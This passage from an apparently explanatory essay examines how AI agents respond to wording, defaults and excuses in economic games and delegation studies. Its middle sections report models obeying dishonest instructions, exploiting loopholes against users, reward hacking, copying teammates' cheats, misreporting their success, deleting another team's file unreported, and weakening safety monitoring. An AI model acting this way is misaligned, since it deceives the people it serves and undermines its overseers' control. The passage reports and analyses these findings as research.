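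Setting a story in the real world or an imaginary one made no difference on average. But in stories about allies in 5th-century politics, GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one, and the other two models showed a similar drop. An invented setting seems a poor reason to be less loyal to an ally. The two sets of stories may have differed in other ways, though, since the researchers generated them separately.

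Changing only a label in an otherwise identical sentence leaves less room for such explanations. In dictator games that Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benevolent Dictators?*, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. Two of the eight models, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, stayed close to an equal split whatever the amount or unit. Einwiller and colleagues note that changing the unit can change the task. Ten kilograms of rice may call for a different division than ten dollars, but replacing "Bitcoin" with its abbreviation doesn't change the task.

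### Steady judgments behind unsteady answers

Wording can also change a model's answer without changing its underlying judgment. In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported a yes-no bias in language models' answers to moral dilemmas. When asked separately whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, models too often gave the same answer to both questions, far more often than human framing effects would suggest. If a model answers "no" to both, neither answer shows whether it supports the action.

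Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, re-examined this finding with ten recent models and 1.35 million trials. A "yes" combines a judgment, a particular word and a position on the page, and any of the three could attract the model. To separate them, Huang compared pairs of questions. Let p₁ be the chance that the model favors an action when it has to say "yes" to do so, and p₂ the chance when it has to say "no". Then

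- stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1
- bias = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Then p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.9, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.8. A model that answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, each 90% of the time, has a stance of 0.8 and a bias of 0.

Huang then reversed the order of the answers and, in further trials, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, so the model favored "no" and whichever answer came last. With neutral labels, it did not clearly favor approving or rejecting.

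To measure the models' judgments without yes-or-no questions, Huang had them rate how acceptable each action was, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's stance typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms. The models also stated decisions in their own words, and these decisions, as classified by a second model, largely agreed with the ratings. So the judgments were fairly stable even though the yes-or-no answers varied widely.

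This weakens the claim that a clever phrase changes a model's moral views, at least when the story stays the same, as it did throughout Huang's experiment. It is less reassuring for someone whose loan or medical request depends on a "yes", because the software that receives the answer acts on the word. The biases were also largest where a model was nearly undecided, so whoever words the question has the most influence over close cases, where people are most likely to want a considered judgment.

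The usual check, which asks the question both ways and compares the answers, can miss both a bias and a reduction in it. On that check, GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off had a bias of only −0.08. But when Huang used neutral labels, the model strongly preferred affirmative verdicts, by 0.42, whatever the verdict was about. More reasoning reduced this preference to 0.22 but left the result of the usual check almost unchanged.

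### One description, many copies

People respond differently to the same misleading page. Some miss a preselected box, while others distrust it or have bought the product before. Copies of one model share the same training and often the same instructions, so a sentence that misleads one copy is likely to mislead many others in the same direction.

In the resource game, a small change to one shared template can make a rare disaster the most likely result. Suppose four copies of GPT-5.4 share the resource, each sees 26 already entered, and each chooses independently with the probabilities in the table. The disaster is that all four take 26, and its chance rises from 0.27⁴, or about 0.5%, with the "pre-selected" sentence to 0.88⁴, or about 60%, with the "pre-filled" sentence.

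Interaction between agents can amplify the effect of framing. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and described the same strategic personality to them in different formats. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the description was plain and in 23.0% when it was more elaborate, a difference of about 75 points. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, the same change in format shifted its cooperation by only about 27 points on average. An agent that defects a little more often gives its partner reasons to defect too, and if the change in format has also affected the partner, both defect more and more.

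The effect was also larger between two agents than against fixed strategies for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was about 9 points smaller for DeepSeek V3.2. Interaction can therefore magnify or reduce an error, and nobody can tell which from tests on a single agent.

Identical copies also make an attack cheaper to prepare. A seller can try a thousand descriptions on a rented copy of a popular model and publish the one that sells best. Doing the same with human shoppers would be slow and expensive, and the results would carry over less reliably from one person to the next. However, a developer who discovers the problem can correct every copy with one update, which isn't possible with human shoppers.

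Differences among models also give some protection. In the resource game, the "pre-filled" sentence that sharply raised GPT-5.4's chance of taking 26 had no such effect on Llama 3.3. But this protection is unreliable, since both supermarket nudges worked on all six models.

### Paying to go around in a circle

An older argument against inconsistent choosers needs only one agent. Suppose an agent owns ticket A. When a trader describes the tickets one way, the agent will pay $1 to swap A for ticket B. When the trader describes them another way, the agent will pay $1 to swap back. After two trades, the agent owns ticket A again and is $2 poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump. They usually illustrate it with circular preferences, like Maurice's before we distinguish staying at home from staying at home as a coward.

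The main reply is that a chooser who can remember past trades and anticipate later ones will see where the trades lead and refuse, so inconsistent preferences cause no losses. This is a good defense of people, who tend to notice when they are buying back their own ticket. It is a weaker defense of an agent that starts each task with no record of the last one, or of a company running many copies of an agent, each of which makes one trade without knowing about the others.

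### Why not ignore descriptions altogether?

People can be steered too, so an agent that replaces a person only has to be no easier to steer than that person. Some models already meet this standard, but more of the current comparisons favor people. In the basket game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the default about as often as people did. However, Halimeh and colleagues report that their agents followed the nudges more than the human shoppers in the experiment they had adapted, and Montero-Porras and colleagues found that models moved toward defaults at least as much as people. These comparisons also don't account for the many copies of a model that the same relabeling could steer.

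A better defense of framing sensitivity is that a speaker's choice of words carries information, as Sher and McKenzie argue. In the earlier example, hearing a doctor quote a survival rate raised the chance from 50% to 67% that the treatment was better. But that increase depends on the doctor having no reason to mislead. A seller who knows that agents respond to survival rates will quote them for every treatment. Hearing one then leaves the chance at 50%, and an agent that still puts it at 67% makes the mistake the seller hoped for. The more predictably agents respond to a description, the less they can learn from it beyond the writer's wish to persuade.

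An agent could avoid all this by attending only to payoffs, but it would make other mistakes. In the arms race, it would overlook everyone outside the two governments. In the refund case, it would ignore a customer who chose the word "lost" because the neighbors had searched their porches and found nothing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives a related reason to favor judgment over rigid rules, that rules can fail to cover an unforeseen situation. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that many human biases work well in many circumstances, so developers who want to remove biases have to decide which to keep, perhaps based on how well each works in practice.

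This reply justifies an agent's use of factual information in a description, but not GPT-5.4's response to "pre-filled" or Gemini's to "BTC", because those words added no information. The refund agent can treat "lost" as a claim about where the parcel is and check it against the tracking record and the customer's account of the search. If the agent pays because the claim holds up, a customer gains nothing by calling a late parcel lost.

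## The case against agents that look for excuses

Suppose a shop manager tells a refund agent to keep payouts low. A customer reports a missing parcel, and the tracking record would show that the courier lost it. The agent could easily open the record, but it rejects the claim without looking. It has said nothing false to the customer, and the manager never told it to cheat anyone.

The agent has avoided the shop's refund rule much as a player in the dictator game avoids a fairness norm by leaving the recipient's payoff hidden. The manager has also gained an excuse, because the instruction was vague and the agent did the unpleasant part. Either problem can occur alone. For example, an agent that checks every fact can still help its user dodge responsibility, and an agent can exploit a loophole its user never wanted it to use.

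### Cheating through an agent

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a die-roll task to study the manager's side of the problem. Participants privately observed ten die rolls and earned one US cent per point they reported. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earns 60.

Some of the 597 participants reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

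- Rules: they stated which number to report for each of the six possible results.
- Examples: they chose training data from an honest reporter, an occasional cheat or someone who always reported 6.
- Goal: they set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| Who reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| Machine, given rules | about 75% |
| Machine, given examples | about 50% |
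| Machine, given a goal | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates were almost the same among those who did. Across the two studies, cheating rose from about 25% with rules to 84–88% with the dial.

To cheat with rules, a person has to write down something like "if the roll is 1, report 6". With a dial, they can turn it toward profit without stating the lie, although false reports are the only way to raise profit in this game. The dial also offers compromise settings, which might tempt people who would never write a false rule. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting cheats.

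Köbis and colleagues had not expected honesty to fall so much when people wrote rules, since someone who writes an explicit false rule can hardly deny being dishonest. Writing one false rule may feel less like lying than making ten false reports. They had also predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated with each interface. Vagueness therefore made cheating easier for people who delegated, but didn't lead more people to delegate.

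### Who refuses a dishonest order

In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. They described 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating and about 15% as asking for as much as possible. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to.

The human and machine agents responded very differently to fully dishonest instructions. The table shows how often each obeyed, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax game, people declared income they had earned by sorting numbers, and a 35% tax on it went to the Red Cross.

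| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Most human agents refused to cheat fully, even though obeying would have earned them more. If 15 of every 100 die-roll instructions ask for full cheating, human agents would carry out about 6 of those 15 and GPT-4 about 14. The difference remained when each kind of agent received instructions written for the other.

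When a human agent refuses an order to cheat, the person who gave it must either cheat openly or not cheat. With a machine that nearly always obeys, that person rarely faces this choice.

Köbis and colleagues then tried three warnings, placed either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. One reminded the model of general principles of fairness and integrity, another called inaccurate die-roll reports dishonest, and the third forbade misreporting. Warnings generally reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The ban worked best, but only at the end of the user's message. Such bans are hard to use widely because a company would have to foresee each kind of cheating and add a matching ban to its customers' requests.

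GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat under all six combinations of warning and placement, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 were harder to deter. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates of obedience are weak evidence of how current models behave. The findings about the people giving instructions are less dated because they concern human behavior.

A machine can serve as an excuse even when it does very little. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave dictator game participants $10 to divide and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, yet about 35% of the dictators chose it, and they gave significantly less than the others.

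Tontrup and Sprigman found that people who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT, as were people who held the AI more responsible. This suggests that the people who chose ChatGPT weren't simply stingier. It fits the idea that they involved it to feel less guilty, much as some dictators paid $1 to leave the game.

Other people seem less willing to accept this excuse. The British raters in the earlier delegation study judged stingy splits more harshly when a language model made them on someone's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Dvorak and co-authors in which people demanded larger offers from a language model than from a person. Delegating may therefore ease someone's conscience without improving their reputation.

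### When the agent chooses the convenient reading

An agent can also find an excuse in the wording of its instructions. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects, such as gold rings. Giving one ring satisfies the request literally, but the user almost certainly wants more than one.

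Llama-3.1-70B exploited the loophole by giving away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (about 66%). It had not misunderstood the request, because when asked separately what the user wanted, it always correctly answered more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood the request equally well but usually gave more than one object.

A second test used rules that combined "and" with "or" but had no commas. Suppose a tax of 30% applies to anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and everyone else pays 10%. An unmarried donor in New York owes 30% if the donation alone is enough, but 10% if the rule applies only to people who live in Texas. Choi and colleagues also swapped the two rates, so a model that always read the sentence the same way would gain on one version and lose on the other.

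The larger models tended to switch to whichever reading was more favorable, though far from always. The tax results are hard to interpret because many models thought the government would prefer the client to pay less, sometimes on the grounds that high rates reduce revenue. A card game with the same ambiguity avoids this problem: the larger models knew their opponent wanted them to score fewer points, but they still often chose the reading that gave them more.

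These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers gave them the goal that conflicted with the user's, so a model that keeps the rings may be serving whoever wrote its background instructions, as a shop assistant might follow a mean-spirited store policy. The experiment shows that models could find and use an excuse, but not that they would look for one unprompted.

### Cheating among current agents

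Newer tests give agents ordinary tasks and count how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its cheating score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

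A capable agent therefore does not have to cheat often, but the rate depends heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

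Cheating also includes behavior that involves no excuse. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not file a report. The agent may have been avoiding a norm by choosing not to check who needed the file, or it may have been careless.

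Models' descriptions of their own cheating provide more direct evidence about excuses. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it analyzed tried to cheat at least some of the time in hacking exercises with explicit limits. When questioned afterward, models called their cheating wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, though the institute thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. Misunderstanding is less likely to explain the cases in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, where Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. In October 2026, OpenAI also described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

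Agents can also treat other agents' behavior as permission. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models. According to Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026), the agents worked on programming exercises that included a faulty automatic test. The instructions prohibited getting around the test and allowed agents to report the fault. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only legitimate work.

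Vaid also changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most copied one marked as rejected. An "accepted" label is evidence about what the grader will let through, but it doesn't change what the instructions forbid. In Spiekermann's terms, an agent that treated the label as permission would be mistaken about the norm, like the proposers who overestimated how many responders would find a coin toss fair.

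The habit also carried over to new problems where agents had no teammates' work to copy. There, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among agents that had seen an empty record. But Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, so an agent can see a bad example without following it.

### Declining to look

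None of these tests measures whether agents avoid facts that would oblige them to act. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) comes closer. Four models each decided whether to launch a system, for example in healthcare or fraud detection, and could first look for evidence of a safety problem. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancellation earned nothing.

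When looking was free and created no duties, all four models always looked. Charging 60 points to look cut the rate to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3, an older OpenAI model. The models could simply have been saving points.

Tafveez then made looking free again but added a duty to fix any problem found. If models avoid knowledge because it creates obligations, this duty should have made them look less often. Yet Sonnet 4.6 still looked 96% of the time and o3 86%. o3's rate fell to 40% only when finding a problem could also delay or cancel the project. When looking meant giving up 60 points, the duty raised GPT-5.5's rate from 33% to 47% and Opus 4.8's from 72% to 92%. Tafveez suggests that the duty may have made looking seem like part of the procedure.

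o3 is a partial exception. In a selected set of cases in which it had declined to look, removing the duty changed its decision 64% of the time, while the same change never affected GPT-5.5 in 23 cases. The models' explanations don't help much here. None cited a wish to stay ignorant, but the coding rules classified any explanation that compared costs and benefits as a calculation of expected value.

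The models also had a self-interested reason to look, since they could lose 150 points if they missed a problem. A selfish dictator gains nothing by learning the recipient's payoff. Tafveez's results therefore don't show whether an agent will look when only someone else would benefit.

Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, plans to test this by having a language model play the hidden-payoff game, with the payoffs visible from the start in some runs. In another condition, as in one of Exley and Kessler's versions, all the money goes to the decision-maker, so ignorance can't serve as an excuse.

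Hua will also vary the model's instructions. In some versions, Hua will tell it to maximize its payoff, follow common ethical norms or imagine that observers will judge its choice, but Hua will never tell it whether to look. The study was still in development when Hua last updated the registration in April 2026, and no results appear to be public yet.

Hua will count two patterns together as evidence of moral wiggle room: the model looks less often when another person's money is at stake than when all the money is its own, and it chooses selfishly more often when payoffs start out hidden than when it sees them. Hua expects neither. The possible results would support different conclusions:

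- If both patterns appear, an agent can behave as if it were looking for an excuse. This would count against the view that such behavior requires a self-image, provided the model has none.
- If the model looks less often but chooses no more selfishly, its ignorance has not served as an excuse.
- If it only chooses more selfishly when payoffs start out hidden, it may just be following the odds, since taking the extra dollar looks harmless on average to a player who hasn't looked.
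- If neither pattern appears, the model does not avoid information in this game. It may still do so in less familiar settings, since the original experiment is famous and probably appears in its training text.

The planned sample may be too small to distinguish these results. Hua will start with 40 runs per condition and stop there if all the differences are below 10 percentage points. If two true rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is about 11 points, so a real 10-point effect would fall below the cutoff about half the time. The estimates would be more precise if the model almost always looked, as Tafveez's models did when looking was free.

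Human judges in the study will also rate informed and uninformed choices that have the same outcome. Hua predicts in one part of the plan that people will blame the uninformed chooser less, and in another that they will blame them more. If raters are more lenient toward a harmful choice when the agent did not look, training it on rewards based on their ratings could teach it not to look.

### Behavior without the human motive

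Hua assumes that language models have no identity, emotions or moral self-concept, and so no self-image to protect by staying ignorant. An agent that forgets each task after finishing it has less reason than a person to protect its future opinion of itself.

An agent that doesn't care how it appears to itself can still learn to cheat. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that GPT-4.1's rate of cheating on other tasks rose from 28% to 78% after researchers trained it on examples of cheating that did little harm. That training didn't require the model to care about its self-image. Britain's AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that training methods strongly affect how often models cheat.

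Hua's assumption about emotions is less secure. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal activity associated with negative emotions came before some of the model's cheating. This does not show that the model felt distress, and it is even weaker evidence of a self-image, which would require the model to represent its own character and act to protect that representation. But developers train models on descriptions of the character they should have, so a model could learn to avoid actions that contradict the description or to explain them away.

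Experiments could narrow down the cause. If the behavior comes only from an instruction, as it may in the gold-ring test, removing the instruction should end it. If it comes from rewards based only on final answers, the agent should skip inconvenient checks even when no one could blame it for the result. A habit copied from human stories is harder to tell apart from a real concern for self-image, because a good enough imitation would include paying to stay ignorant and looking up the payoff after choosing. Disguising the game might help, since an imitation should weaken as the situation becomes less like those people have written about.

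The customer whose parcel went missing loses the same amount whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters to the developer. Making ignorance look bad might get a person to check the record, but the developer cannot assume that it will work on an agent.

### Do excuses keep the peace?

Among people, a flimsy excuse can be socially useful. Someone who says they are busy on Saturday avoids telling a friend that the party sounds dull, and the friend can accept the excuse without believing it. Loopholes offer a similar way out. Choi and colleagues draw on research by Bridgers and co-authors, which found that people's use of loopholes depends partly on who is asking. An employee might obey a boss, refuse a subordinate and use a loophole with an equal, for example by adding one sheet when a coworker asks them to put "some paper" in the printer.

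This defense of excuses assumes that an agent has some sense of when an excuse will be tolerated. The models in Choi and colleagues' study showed little sign of this. Those that exploited the loophole gave away only one object even when they had 10,000, regardless of the object's value. The relationship between the characters in a story also had no consistent effect on how often models used loopholes.

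An agent also needs the protection of an excuse less than a person does. A person who openly refuses a friend or a boss may damage a relationship they depend on, while a refund agent can tell the manager that it won't reject a claim without checking the record. The manager may be annoyed but will know what the agent did. If the agent instead hides its refusal by choosing a convenient reading of the instruction, the manager may give the same instruction to a thousand copies of the agent without knowing that anything is wrong.

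Part of the defense applies to agents too, because they can accept other people's excuses. If a customer blames a late reply on a busy week and nothing depends on whether that is true, the agent has no reason to investigate. It can also help its user decline the party without saying it sounds dull. Both responses spare someone embarrassment and leave nobody worse off, unlike leaving the tracking record closed.

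## What outcome-based rewards make predictable

An agent that rejects a refund claim without opening the tracking record has found a gap in a rule. An outcome-based reward seems to leave no such gap, because it depends only on who ends up with what. An agent trained on one should gain nothing from calling a parcel "late" instead of "lost", or from not knowing which it is. Its behavior ought to be predictable, but that could mean three different things:

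- Its choice stays the same when someone changes only the words.
- Anyone can work out its choice in advance from a written function.
- Its choice stays acceptable when it searches hard for whatever scores highest.

An agent that always grabs all the money is immune to relabeling and easy to predict, yet hardly anyone would want it.

### Working out whether an agent will look

The hidden-payoff game shows what a written function can do. As before, A pays the agent $6 and B pays it $5, while the recipient gets $1 from A and $5 from B if interests conflict, and the reverse if they agree, with equal odds. Suppose the agent's utility is

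U = own dollars + w × recipient's dollars

where w is how much the agent values a dollar for the recipient compared with a dollar for itself.

If interests conflict, A is worth 6 + w and B is worth 5 + 5w, so the agent prefers the fair option only if w is above 0.25. If interests agree, A is better for any w from zero up. At w = 0.5, the values are:

| Plan | Interests conflict | Interests agree | Average |
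|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A without looking | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Choose B without looking | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Look, then choose the better option | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The agent looks because looking yields 8.0 and not looking yields 7.5, and it would pay up to 50 cents to look. At any w from 0 to 0.25, it cares too little about the recipient to give up A, so it takes A whatever it learns and is indifferent to looking.

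Free information can't make this kind of agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it. The agent would therefore never pay to stay ignorant, as some people did, and if it is generous enough, it does better by looking first. This doesn't depend on the simple form of the function. With Fehr and Schmidt's function and β = 0.5, choosing without looking is worth 4.5 and looking first is worth 5.25.

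An outcome-based agent can still skip a check that costs something. If interests conflict only 2% of the time, the check is worth 2 cents to an agent with w = 0.5, so the agent will not pay 3 cents for it. Anyone who knows the odds and the cost can predict when the agent will skip the check, though the unlucky recipient might still object.

Renaming the options cannot change any of these results, except in a tie. At w = 0.2, the agent scores the same whether or not it looks, so a preselected button could determine which it does.

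### The same agent with a stranger's money

The agent with w = 0.5 seems considerate in the hidden-payoff game, but it keeps all $10 in the dictator game. Its utility from keeping x dollars is x + 0.5 × (10 − x), or 5 + 0.5x, which rises with every dollar kept. If the stranger starts with $5, the agent takes that too, even if the stranger earned the money by sorting mail. An agent with w above 1 gives everything away. No value of w makes an agent prefer an equal split to every other division.

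Fehr and Schmidt's function does better here, since an agent with β above 0.5 splits equally in both versions of the game. But the function does not account for where the money came from. If the agent has $2 and the stranger has earned $8, the agent takes $3 so that each has $5. A payoff reward treats taking and not giving alike, so it cannot protect earnings, promises or property unless the designer adds information about them to the outcome.

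### What groups of learning agents do

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned Fehr and Schmidt's function into a reward for groups of programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. For agent i in a group of n, the reward at each step is

u_i = r_i − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

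where r_i is what the agent has just collected and the sums run over the other agents. Agents collect rewards at different moments, so the function compares running totals, e, which fade over time. At each step, the computer multiplies the old total by a fixed fraction and adds the new reward.

Five agents played two video games in which they collected apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, and never in an area the agents have stripped bare. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both.

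Disliking inequality helped, but which kind helped depended on the game. In Cleanup, groups did well when all five agents disliked being ahead, and two of them regularly did the cleaning. Disliking being behind did not help in Cleanup, but it helped a lot in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had the trait, because that agent fined the others for taking too much. Hughes and colleagues warn that agents who dislike being ahead are easy to exploit, so most of the group must share that trait for it to work.

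McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different reward based on social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own results against those of others. They expressed it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = own reward − k × |target angle − θ|

The weight k sets how much reaching the target counts in the agent's reward. A target of 0° means all the reward goes to the agent, 45° means the agent gets the same as the others' average, and 90° means all of it goes to the others. McKee and colleagues trained groups of 30 agents, five of which played at a time, on Cleanup and on a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In the table, an equality score of 1 means every agent earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

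| Target angle | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Harvest, the groups made up entirely of altruists earned the most, but a few agents collected most of the reward, since some agents have to eat the apples even when all of them aim to leave the reward to others. McKee and colleagues did not expect this result, and a designer who looked only at total reward would have missed it. The mixed groups shared the reward more evenly, and in Cleanup they also earned far more. In both games, median earnings were higher in mixed groups than in uniform ones. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*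 (2023) continued this work and found that mixing orientations makes agents behave in meaningfully different ways.

These experiments weaken the claim that a written function lets people predict behavior. The claim holds for one agent facing one choice with known odds. In a group, each agent also responds to what the others have learned so far, and chance events early in training can matter. McKee and colleagues trained four all-altruist groups on Cleanup with the same function, and the groups' total rewards averaged 564, with a standard deviation of 235. Designers could not have predicted these totals from the function alone, so they have to run the training to learn the results.

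### Training a language model on a function

Language models raise another difficulty, because they learn about a game by reading a description of it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o to follow written utility functions. One function was purely selfish and counted only the agent's own expected payoff. The other was

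U = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

with κ = 0.5. The added term captures Kant's idea of acting only in ways that one could want everyone to act. Although Lu and colleagues call this version moral, its function also uses nothing but payoffs, so relabeling cannot change its value either.

Each version learned from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Every example had different payoffs and showed the step-by-step calculation of the best strategy. A computer had derived these worked answers from the functions, and the models were trained to imitate them, without reinforcement learning.

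They then tested each version 50 times on 18 games, including two types that were not used in training. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who either returns a share or keeps it all. In the ultimatum game, a player who received the worst offer got 15 points for accepting it and 10 for refusing. The table compares the choices the selfish function requires with those the models made. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model built for step-by-step reasoning, had none of this training.

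| Choice | Selfish function | GPT-4o trained on it | Ordinary GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after the other player has cooperated | Never | 0% | 98% | 1% |
| Return money in the trust game | Never | 55% | 95% | 0% |
| Accept the worst ultimatum offer | Always | 0% | 54% | 100% |

Training on a selfish function made GPT-4o perfectly selfish as the second player in the prisoner's dilemma, the game it had practiced. In the trust game, it still gave money back more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, it turned down 15 points to get 10, which ordinary GPT-4o did only about half the time, so the training made it less selfish on that offer.

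The model also made mistakes in the game it had practiced, always cooperating when it moved first. In one test game, a player earned 90 points for defecting alone, 45 if both cooperated, 15 if both defected and 10 for cooperating alone. The model estimated a 50% chance that the other player would cooperate if it cooperated, and 47% if it defected. By those estimates, cooperating would earn an average of 0.50 × 45 + 0.50 × 10 = 27.5 points, and defecting would earn 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15, or about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training examples included too many games in which opening with cooperation was the better choice.

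The moral version also missed its target, though by less. The κ estimated from its choices was 0.41 instead of 0.5. Its choices also showed a strong dislike of being ahead (β = 0.44), although its function had no term for this.

So a person who had read the functions could have predicted which way training would move the models, but not many of their actual choices. This is probably partly because GPT-4o is an older model, from 2024. o3-mini came much closer to the selfish function with no special training, and newer models may well follow a written function better still. The test was also demanding because it used unfamiliar games. *MoralReason* (2025) criticizes an earlier study, in which Tennant and co-authors trained a model on utilitarian and duty-based rewards, for using test games too similar to the training games to show that the model had learned a general principle.

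### An invariant reward and a policy that reads

An agent's policy is what it has learned to do in each situation. A language model's policy can respond to wording even when the reward doesn't depend on it, because the model's input is the whole description of the situation. Training corrects this response only if the examples include the wording that triggers it.

Lu and colleagues trained variants of both agents without cues about the agent's identity. They conclude that these cues had limited effects, but in the trust game the selfish agent returned money 55% of the time with the cues and 9% of the time without them. The payoffs and the selfish function were the same in both cases.

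They also had pairs of agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. One set of instructions stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The market was identical under both. Two selfish firms competing in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93.

| Agents | Price, long-run profit stressed | Price, undercutting mentioned | Difference |
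|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the selfish function | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| Trained on the moral function | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.20 |

Training on a function reduced the effect of the instructions by about a fifth for the selfish agent and a third for the moral one, though these differences are rough because each pair had only three runs. Some effect was reasonable, because the instructions gave advice as well as changing the emphasis, but most of it survived training on functions that do not include the instructions. Models without such training also respond to context. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found that all nine models tested cooperated more when the same games came with a moral story.

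Lu and colleagues also asked the agents to imagine themselves as passengers in a self-driving car that protects its passengers at all costs, and to rate their willingness to buy it from 0 to 100. A selfish buyer should want this car, but the selfish agent's average answer was 0 when the other passenger was a family member and about 1 when it was a coworker. The researchers caution that OpenAI's earlier safety training may push the model toward answers that minimize harm. If so, the selfish function was only one influence on the agent, and the written formula left out the others.

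### When the reward leaves something out

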